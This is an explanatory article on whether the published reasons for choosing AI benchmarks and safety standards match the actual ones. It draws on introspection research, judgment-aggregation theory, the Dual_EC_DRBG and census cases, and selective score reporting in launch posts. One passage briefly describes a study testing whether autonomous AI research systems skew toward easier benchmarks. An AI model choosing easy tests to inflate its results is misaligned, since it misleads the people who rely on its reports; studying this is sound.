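# Stated and actual reasons for choosing AI benchmarks and safety standards

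## Who chooses AI tests and standards, and what counts as a reason

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers quote them to show that a method works, and legislators have begun to write benchmarks into law. Most of the people and organizations that choose benchmarks, or the safety standards that developers must meet, publish a reason for their choice. It is hard to find out whether that reason determined the choice, because people often misreport the causes of their own decisions and a committee may have no single reason to report.

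The choice of benchmark can steer a whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a speech benchmark introduced in 1987 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped to bring on a long slump in AI research because the AI systems of the time could not beat plain statistical methods on it. In 2012 a neural network won easily on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the field moved towards deep learning. *Benchmarking Culture*, an essay by a researcher with nearly 25 years in machine learning, also credits the ImageNet contest with the present use of neural networks. Both accounts explain a large change by a single cause, as the essayist partly admits, but both suggest that whoever sets the test has some power over what researchers build.

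### What there is to choose

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for answers identical to the correct one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its users say it measures, so it depends on their claim as much as on the questions. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning.

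An evaluation suite is the set of benchmarks and other tests that one organization runs on a model. HELM, a large research suite, has results for 142 models on 51 benchmarks.

The harness is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and budget. It can change the score. In the original GSM8K tests, the model had a calculator, and the problems are harder without one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with HELM's, which came from prompts containing a few worked examples. Its own prompts contained none. On ten shared benchmarks the two sets of model rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On four others, where the model had to write out an answer in exactly the right form, the correlation was 0.25, and the paper gives the difference in prompts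 as the likely cause. Only three models appear in both datasets, so these numbers are rough.

A safety standard is a written requirement, voluntary or binding, for what a developer or system must do or show to count as safe enough. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, high-risk AI systems must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing compliance, so choosing a standard soon leads to choosing tests.

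### Who chooses, and what they stand to gain

The company or laboratory that builds a model (the developer) picks the scores for its launch announcement and may write its own safety thresholds. Good scores help it sell and raise money, and a lenient threshold means less work. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. *Benchmarking Culture* describes the launch of GPT-4, when OpenAI advertised the model's answers on standardised tests and breathless press coverage followed.

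Benchmark authors and leaderboard operators decide what goes into a public test and how to rank models on it. They gain standing, and sometimes funding or customers, when others adopt the test, but lose much of that once every model scores near the top.

An outside evaluator tests models that other people built and often needs the developer's permission to access them. It therefore risks losing access if it chooses a test that embarrasses the developer, although a dramatic result also brings attention. *Benchmarking Culture* objects that nonprofits which measure coding agents draw on the same money as the AI companies, but the essay gives no figures.

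Members of a standards committee have their own interests, and so does whoever pays them. A standard that matches an employer's existing product saves that employer money and may force a rival to redesign its own. So it matters who sits on bodies such as the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act.

A government agency wants a test or standard that it can defend before a court or legislature and that its staff can apply. It may also want the choice to serve a trade or security policy. The choice can have large consequences. For example, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, and so which companies have extra duties.

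When people have an interest in the outcome, that is a reason to check their stated reasons, but it proves nothing by itself. Eriksson and colleagues all work for the European Commission, which has to make the AI Act work and might well prefer the public to trust benchmarks. Their review of about 100 studies nevertheless gives nine reasons to be cautious about benchmarks.

### The good reason, the actual reason and the published reason

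According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is one that a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favouring an action. A motivating reason is one that the person acting sees as favouring the action, and that guides her. A published choice also has a stated reason, the justification the chooser gives, which may or may not match the other two.

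The actual reason for a choice is the factor without which the choice would have been different. Actual reasons include more than motivating reasons, because a factor can change a person's choice without that person noticing it.

The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may also reflect how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and found that rankings on BBQ accuracy tracked rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The gap in average correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial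 model releases.

The finding weakens the case for using BBQ accuracy to test for bias, but it doesn't show why any developer chose BBQ. Suppose three developers each publish the same reason, "to measure bias". The first believed that BBQ measures bias and chose it for that reason, so the stated reason is the actual one, even if it is a poor one. The second knowingly chose BBQ because its models score well there. Its stated reason is a pretext, meaning one that the chooser knows is not the actual reason. The third copied a rival's list of tests out of habit and has since come to believe that it chose BBQ to measure bias. Its stated reason is a rationalisation, meaning one that the chooser sincerely believes but that did not produce the choice. The wording is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Courts have developed tests for pretext in employment and administrative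 cases, and they also have to look beyond the wording.

Safety benchmarks give whoever chooses them more scope to favor a particular model than capability benchmarks do. In the same study, benchmarks that shared a capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked the models in broadly similar ways. Correlations among bias benchmarks were often close to zero or negative, as were those among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content. A developer whose model gets mediocre results on one bias benchmark may therefore find another, equally valid one on which it leads. Desai and colleagues do not attribute the weak agreement to poor design, since a concept like bias may have several sides. This makes pretexts harder to detect, because nearly every selection can be defended with a respectable argument.

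### Why a mismatch need not be a lie

The classic evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from social psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly. Position was the actual reason for many of these shoppers' choices, and the reasons they gave were, if sincere, rationalisations.

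Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation explain their choice using a theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than by introspection. In a study that supports this view, they gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description thought it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Reading the description gave students no better knowledge of its effect than guessing would have.

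In another study, students watched a teacher behave either warmly or coldly. The experiment showed that disliking the cold version led students to rate his accent, mannerisms and appearance as irritating, but they insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, an engineer who likes a benchmark because everyone at the office uses it could come to think its questions are well written, and later cite their quality as the reason for liking it.

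The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor the experimenters varied may also have been one necessary cause among several, in which case a shopper who named another cause was not simply mistaken.

Later work on "choice blindness" has drawn similar doubts. In these experiments, people pick the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter hands them the face they rejected, and they explain why they chose it. *People confabulate with high confidence* treats these explanations as a striking illusion of introspection, but notes that other studies find people reasonably well informed about what drove their decisions. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that many participants notice the swap, and points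 out that a person may notice it and say nothing.

The main recent evidence that people can accurately describe how they choose comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Across five studies, people chose between options that differed on several attributes, such as homes to rent or films, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred the process from the choices and compared it with the descriptions. Accuracy varied a good deal from person to person but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Choosing a benchmark on cost, coverage and difficulty is more like renting a home than picking among identical stockings, so this result should raise one's trust in the accounts of sincere choosers, though not of insincere ones.

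*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on one, but not why that one struck her as better. This argument may defend introspection, but it does little to support published reasons, because the actual reason for a choice is what caused it.

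Nisbett and Wilson's own rule of thumb still holds. People's reports of their reasons tend to be accurate when the real influence was salient and is a plausible cause of the choice. Price meets both conditions, so a team that says it chose a test because it was cheaper is probably right. The order of a shortlist is neither salient nor a plausible cause, so a team may not report its influence accurately. Self-interest is harder to judge because it is plausible and often salient, but the chooser has a motive to leave it out. A team that doesn't mention self-interest may be concealing it, may not have noticed it, or may not have been influenced by it.

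### When the chooser is a committee

A committee may have no single reason for its choice, even if each member knows their own. Suppose three members vote for the same benchmark: one thinks it the most valid, another already has the software to run it, and the third works for a company whose product does well on it. If the secretary writes "validity" in the minutes, only the first member's reason is recorded.

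Each member has an actual reason, but whether the committee has one depends on its voting rule. If a simple majority decides and the benchmark were not valid, the first member would change sides, but the motion would still pass by two votes to one. The same would happen if only the convenience or only the employer's advantage were missing. No single consideration made the difference to the outcome, so the committee has no single actual reason. If the vote must be unanimous, removing any one of the three considerations would have defeated the motion. The committee then has three actual reasons, and the minutes record only one. Under either rule, the recorded reason is one member's actual reason, and the secretary may have written it in good faith because validity was the only argument anyone made aloud.

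Even when committee members vote honestly on published criteria, their decision can have no coherent reason behind it. Suppose the committee adopts a benchmark only if it is valid, affordable and uncontaminated (its questions have not leaked into the models' training data). The members judge as follows.

| | Valid? | Affordable? | Uncontaminated? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
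| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every criterion passes by two votes to one, but adoption fails by three votes to none. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with the same pattern, in which three employees decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The puzzle began in law, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager noticed that a three-judge court can find by majority both that a contract existed and that the defendant breached it, while only one judge holds the defendant liable.

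List and Pettit describe two ways to resolve this. A conclusion-driven committee votes only on adoption, and here it refuses the benchmark unanimously. It then has trouble writing the letter of refusal, because for every criterion it could cite, two of its three members think the benchmark passed. A premise-driven committee votes on each criterion and derives its decision from the results. It adopts the benchmark and can truthfully report that majorities found it valid, affordable and uncontaminated, although no member believes all three things or would have adopted it alone. A committee might also overrule one of its own majorities to make the record consistent, but that would look much like a pretext to an outsider who had seen the original votes.

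A more sophisticated voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit call a set of judgments rational if it is complete (it gives a verdict on every proposition), consistent, and closed under logic (it includes whatever follows from it). They prove that no procedure can always turn rational individual judgments into rational collective ones if it counts all members equally and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) presents this theorem as the first of many similar results. Premise-driven voting avoids the impossibility by treating the conclusion differently from the criteria, but it ignores what members think of the conclusion.

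Longer checklists can widen the gap. If ten members judge ten criteria and each finds a different one unmet, every criterion has 90% support but nobody favours adoption.

### How much justification benchmark authors publish

Benchmark authors often do not state their reasons, so nobody can check those reasons against the evidence. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly from recent years and none later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. The team had first compared the model's decisions with human labels on a sample of 50 papers, where it reached an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 84%. Then 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an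 old one.

Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity. The other 46.6%, a little over 200 papers, introduced a test without arguing that it measures what it should. The reviewers gave credit even when authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers offered more demanding support, such as comparing the benchmark with others for the same phenomenon (35.2%) or with a human baseline (32.4%). Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest have little way of knowing whether one model's lead is due to chance.

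The review also found that in 12.3% of the papers every test question came from an easily available dataset, and that another 27.0% relied partly on such datasets. Authors seldom present convenience as a merit, but it was probably an actual reason for the choice in at least some of these papers, whatever reason the introduction states.

These percentages are estimates from papers that were difficult to code. Each of 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Conference authors have to persuade referees, so the share of all benchmarks that come with an argument for their validity may well be lower than 53.4%.

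## How to tell whether the stated reason was the actual one

To find out whether a stated reason was the actual one, an investigator has to look beyond its wording to the circumstances of the choice. Five tests rely on internal records, the alternatives the chooser rejected, the order of events, the chooser's conduct once its criterion became inconvenient, and what choosers say in confidence. Two disputes outside AI, one over a cryptographic standard and one over a US census question, left enough evidence to try most of these tests.

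### Records

Minutes, emails, testimony and leaked files may contain a different reason from the published one. They are also the best way to tell a pretext from a rationalisation, because they can show what the chooser knew at the time.

Getting access to internal records usually takes a court order, a freedom-of-information request or a leak, and it may come very late. In the 1970s the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard for its own sensitive data. Critics distrusted it because its key was short and because the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, had helped to evaluate it. As Kostyuk and Landau recount in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), an internal NSA history confirmed decades later that pressure from the agency had forced the adoption of a 56-bit key, although the designer, IBM, had wanted 64 bits.

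Even an organization that searches its own files may find little evidence of why it made a choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, tried to work out how it had come to adopt a bad one. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, reports in the talk *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that old drafts, minutes and internal analyses were often hard to find because each author had handled them differently.

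An email can also mislead an investigator, because it shows only the motive of the person who wrote it, who may have been one of ten people voting. And people who expect their emails to be disclosed keep their motives out of them, so finding no email that contradicts the stated reason is only weak evidence of honesty.

### Consistency

An investigator can test a stated reason by applying the stated criterion to every alternative and checking whether it leads to the same choice. Suppose a developer says it chose a benchmark because the questions are hard and have not leaked. If another benchmark was harder, had leaked less and cost no more to run, the stated reason cannot be the whole explanation. The developer may still be honest, since it may not have known about the other benchmark or may have misjudged it.

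The test works only if the investigator knows which options the chooser had and how they compare. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) sets up those conditions to find out whether AI systems that do research on their own prefer easy benchmarks. The researchers made their own benchmarks at different levels of difficulty, because a system choosing among well-known ones might pick the most popular. They asked the systems to select four out of 20, and they treat a significant skew towards the easier ones as a sign of inappropriate selection.

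Even then, a single selection is weak evidence. If 10 of the 20 benchmarks were easy and someone picked four at random, all four would be easy about 4% of the time (210 of the 4,845 possible sets). That result looks suspicious from one person, but if 50 people picked at random, about two of them would get it.

It is also easy to pass this test with a criterion as vague as "to measure bias", which fits many benchmarks equally well.

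### Timing

An organization that chose its tests before running them cannot have picked them for the results of that run. Choosing in advance is therefore strong evidence for the stated reason, provided that an outsider can verify the date. But a developer that has tested last year's model on the same benchmarks could still have chosen them for the results it expected, because it has a fair idea of how this year's model will do.

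If officials made a decision in spring and thought of the justification in autumn, the justification did not produce the decision. An investigator therefore needs to date both the choice and the reason, but can usually establish only when someone first wrote the reason down, which may be long after they first thought of it.

A choice made after the results are in can be innocent. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) surveyed 61 people who research or build text-generation systems. Of those who pay crowd workers to judge the output, 47% said they always or often do so only for models that have already scored well on automatic metrics. One interviewee explained that there were too many models to choose from, though to an outsider the practice looks like cherry-picking. Even when the reason is innocent, the practice can bias the results, because human judges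 sometimes prefer models eliminated for low metric scores.

### Reversal

Choosers can easily uphold a criterion that favours them, so their behaviour is more informative once the criterion starts to favour someone else. If a developer has called an independent leaderboard the best evidence of quality, and keeps quoting it after a rival takes first place, the criterion probably had some influence on the original choice.

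Dropping a benchmark after losing the lead on it is weaker evidence against the stated reason than keeping it would be in favor. Benchmarks do stop being useful when models reach the top of the scale or the questions leak into training data, and a developer can truthfully cite either problem. It helps to check whether the developer still quotes other benchmarks that have the same problem but on which it leads.

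Keeping a test can also be very weak evidence that the stated reason for choosing it was the actual one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers keep some metrics mainly to compare new systems with old ones, a habit they liken to technical debt. The reversal test can't be applied on the day of the choice, because the investigator has to wait until the chooser's results change.

### Asking the choosers

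People may admit in a confidential interview what they would not put in a paper. Zhou and colleagues held such interviews with 18 practitioners from 12 organizations, then ran a survey, and asked directly about the reasons for choosing a test. Their study predates ChatGPT, so the results describe a period when researchers relied heavily on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a text by how much of its wording matches a reference text.

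When survey participants ranked what guided their evaluations, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations (67% of academics and 43% of the others). The availability of datasets and metrics came next, at 36%. Only 29% named maintaining performance in deployed systems (12% of academics and 46% of the others). Of all participants, 57% always or often used metrics developed for a different task, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, which Zhou and colleagues call a "kitchen sink" approach.

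The intended audience helps explain these answers. Reporting results in a paper was a goal for 77% of participants, and one interviewee complained that reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks a team had run. Researchers seldom say in their papers that they chose a metric out of convention or convenience, so these less flattering answers are fairly credible. But the survey cannot show how many people picked a metric because their own system did well on it, since even anonymous respondents have a motive to leave that out. Zhou and colleagues also recruited through their own contacts and social media, and they call their percentages only indicative.

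*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five people who build safety benchmarks. The participants thought safety benchmarks ought to measure progress, allow comparison between companies and help hold developers accountable. But those in industry based their own safety decisions on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often develop and publicize safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another worried that benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety, but she blamed the quality of the benchmarks rather than anyone's motives.

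If companies do not rely on published benchmarks to decide whether a product is safe, then "we use this benchmark to make sure that our model is safe" is a doubtful reason for quoting one. But five interviews can't establish that this is common, and the remark about PR is one person's opinion of other people's motives. The interviewees' roles also matter. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 designers, engineers, marketers and others who build products on existing models, and it treats their evaluation problems as distinct from traditional benchmarking. Their answers would provide little evidence about why a laboratory chose the benchmarks for a launch.

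Anonymity also does nothing to prevent sincere mistakes like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess. Computers produce them with an algorithm called a random-number generator, which stretches a little physical randomness into a long series of numbers. In June 2006 NIST published a standard, Special Publication 800-90, that approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short), came from the NSA.

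Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number, but it is practically impossible to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number s. To produce output, it computes sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next secret number.

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person can recover the point sQ by trying at most 65,536 values for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying by d then gives

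d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret, from which all later output follows. Nobody can feasibly compute d from P and Q alone, but whoever generates the points can easily arrange to know it.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the reasons people gave when the NSA proposed this generator and NIST accepted it. The generator was thousands of times slower than its competitors, but a presenter at a 2004 NIST workshop claimed that it offered "increased assurance" because its security rests on a hard mathematical problem. When members of a standards committee raised the possibility of a back door, the NSA replied that it had generated the points P and Q in a secure, classified way and wanted devices already using them to be able to get federal certification.

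These reasons are not very consistent with what NIST did. If the aim was assurance, NIST could have replaced P and Q with points generated so that anyone could verify that nobody knows d. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, calls this the "obvious choice". The editors instead kept the original points, which at least one vendor had already implemented, and allowed users to generate their own. But the standard advised users against doing so, and a product that used its own points could not get certified. Bernstein and colleagues note that NIST could have met the NSA's stated need by recommending new points and keeping the old ones as an option. However, the ban on certifying other points may have been an oversight, because it was already in a June 2004 draft and nobody changed it when the editors allowed users to generate their own.

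A March 2007 revision raises a similar doubt. It added a step to the algorithm, officially to limit the damage if a thief obtained the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler, more efficient way to get the same protection. The step NIST adopted also made the back door work in many cases where the 2006 version had blocked it.

NIST had warnings before it published. Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft researcher, reported the possible back door to the standards committee in 2005. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was biased, or not quite random. Comments were due by 1 February, but NIST acted on other comments that arrived on 3 February and 31 March, so lateness alone does not explain why the bias stayed in. Kelsey concedes that the bias violated NIST's own requirements.

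All this made Dual EC look suspicious, and the records contained evidence about its purpose. In September 2013, newspapers published NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the documents described efforts to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards, and a classified memo called getting this standard approved "a challenge in finesse". An email from October 2004, which became public in 2014, is more specific. Kelsey had asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at the workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have been generated in a safer way, but that the NSA had vetoed the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

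NSA officials have since offered innocent explanations. Richard George, a former technical director, said in 2014 that he had told the standard's editors that nobody else would use something so ugly and slow. That claim is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, called its continued support for the algorithm "regrettable". Threatpost's *NSA Official* reports that he wrote that the cost to the Defense Department of deploying a new algorithm had not been an adequate reason for that support. Cost may well have been one of the NSA's reasons, but it does not explain why Johnson had to keep quiet about a safer Q.

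The records therefore show that the NSA's stated reasons were very probably a pretext. This is still partly an inference, because nobody outside the agency has seen d.

The same tests give the opposite result for NIST. In an early draft, Kelsey annotated his account of Dual EC's security with a note that began "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. NIST did look into the possible back door, but Kostyuk and Landau report that it asked whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm, not whether someone could have. Outside experts who reviewed the episode blamed a lack of expertise and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014).

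NIST also did fairly well on reversal. In 2007 it refused to withdraw Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. Within five days of the first newspaper reports of such evidence, it reopened the standard for comment, and later that month it advised against using the algorithm. It issued a draft without Dual EC in April 2014 and the final version in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST would have taken the same steps if it had wanted to rescue its reputation, so they support its sincerity without proving it. Most likely, NIST believed a pretext that the NSA had offered.

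### The census question

In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), his stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. The Census Bureau had advised him against the question because, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case*, it expected fewer responses and a less accurate count. States, cities and campaign groups sued.

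The courts disagreed about whether Ross had acted consistently. The trial judge found that he had acted irrationally given the evidence and his own stated criteria, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief against the question. The Supreme Court held that the evidence did support his decision (Congressional Research Service, 2019), so he would have won if consistency had been the only test.

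Ross lost because internal records showed that he wanted the citizenship question before he had the stated reason for it. The lawsuit had forced the government to disclose these documents. According to the Court's summary, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), Ross had been determined to reinstate the question from the time he took office. His staff explored whether another agency would ask for the data, and he then contacted the Attorney General himself to ask whether the Justice Department would. He adopted the Voting Rights Act reason "late in the process". In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back to his department. The administration dropped the question that July.

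Ross maintained that the request had come from the Justice Department, so his account was of little use until lawyers could compare it with the documents. The reversal test did not apply because he made only one decision, and his criterion never favored an outcome he didn't want.

Lower courts had noted Ross's consultations with hard-line immigration advocates in the White House, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019). The Court's majority did not say what his actual reason was, and it did not need to, because it was enough that he had decided before he had the reason he gave.

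### What the law requires of public bodies

American courts rarely go this far. Under their usual rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganization, citing earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and would not consider whether some other reason might. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience and policy, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

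The rule prevents government lawyers from inventing a better reason once a case reaches court, but it does not ensure that the reason on file was the actual one. An agency may also have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one, and judges normally do not object to that. The census case was unusual because the sole stated reason seemed contrived, according to the passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judicial review would be an "empty ritual" if courts accepted such a reason.

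Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The statement must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but it can meet this requirement even if the reasons are incorrect. An applicant who thinks the institution had a different purpose from the stated one can plead misuse of powers under Article 263, but needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that it acted solely or mainly for that other purpose. Such pleas seldom succeed. In one that did, *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), the Court of Justice annulled an appointment because the Council had held the competition for the post solely to give it to a particular official.

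These rules do not apply to a private developer's choice of benchmark. *Chenery* governs agencies, and the treaty articles govern acts of EU bodies. A company that puts a benchmark in a launch announcement exercises no public power, so a court has no legal act to annul and no official file to inspect. The company need not give any reason. The rules can matter for AI when a public body makes the decision, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. For private choices, outsiders usually lack the kind of records that were decisive in the Dual EC and census cases.

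### How little a convenient result proves

An outsider often knows only that the chooser had an interest and that the result served it. For example, a developer might announce a model using a benchmark on which the model leads, and say that it chose the benchmark for its validity. The choice counts here as self-serving if the developer would have chosen differently had its model not led, whether or not it realizes this, and as honest otherwise.

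All the numbers that follow are assumptions, for illustration only. Before seeing the score, an observer thinks that 30% of such choices are self-serving. A self-serving developer ends up with a flattering benchmark 95% of the time. An honest one does so 60% of the time, because developers train their models for the abilities that they consider important, and naturally regard tests of those abilities as the valid ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of the two rates:

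(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 0.68

Odds of 0.68 to 1 are a probability of about 40%, so the flattering result has raised the observer's suspicion from 30% to about 40%. An honest choice is still more likely. The developer's commercial interest does not raise the probability further, because the observer already included it in the initial 30%.

The answer depends heavily on how often honest developers get flattering results. If that rate were 20% rather than 60%, the same evidence would raise the probability to 67%. People who disagree about whether a choice looks suspicious may actually disagree about this rate, which outsiders usually can't measure.

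Suppose a leaked email tells staff to find a benchmark on which the model comes first. Assume that such an email would surface in 20% of self-serving cases and 1% of honest ones, whatever the score. The email then multiplies the odds that the choice was self-serving by 20, which raises the probability from 40% to 93%. If investigators look for such an email and find nothing, the probability falls only to about 35%, because most self-serving developers would not have left one.

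## Which benchmarks developers put in their launch announcements

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a post with a table of benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that these posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where people learn how models compare. The developer chooses which scores to include, and outsiders seldom know which ones were left out.

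### From internal tests to the published table

A developer probably runs more tests than it publishes. Before announcing a model, it has to decide which tests to run, how to run them, which rival models to compare with, which results to publish, and how to describe what each test measures. Any of these decisions can change how good the model looks.

How a developer runs a test can matter as much as which test it picks. Chan gives an example in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. But OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to write out its reasoning step by step, while the rival models were tested without that prompt. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so most of its lead came from the prompt. OpenAI's caption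 mentioned the prompt but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

A developer can also run a test at several settings and keep the best result. According to a footnote in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, every score in its table comes from whichever reasoning effort setting did best. Picking the highest of several noisy results inflates the score. If five settings were equally good and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five would overstate the model's ability by about 2.3 points on average. In practice, more effort often helps, so the inflation is probably smaller.

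Other footnotes in the same post describe changes to the harness. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI used its own harness and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it gave Astra a message asking for clean code without unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimize this message for the test. Disclosing the changes lets readers weigh these reasons, but the post does not give Astra's scores without them.

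Developers also choose which version of a rival's model to compare theirs with. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found results for both. Anthropic may have acted in good faith, since OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, and Chan does not think using the old scores was unreasonable. He also warns that developers may exaggerate without meaning to, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

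Even scores in the same row can come from different test procedures. In the Astra table, the Claude scores on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, come from a version of the test with three modifications. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on a health benchmark.

### The reasons developers give

Developers often say they dropped a benchmark because of contamination or saturation (the best models all score near the maximum). They tend to justify new benchmarks as relevant to users. All of these can be good reasons, and outsiders can check whether a developer applies them consistently.

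Saturation explains some omissions well. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found that, as of August 2026, none of the four leading models they looked at had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, although it was far behind the leaders on harder tests. The leading developers had no obvious reason to hide their results on tests where a weaker model scores so highly.

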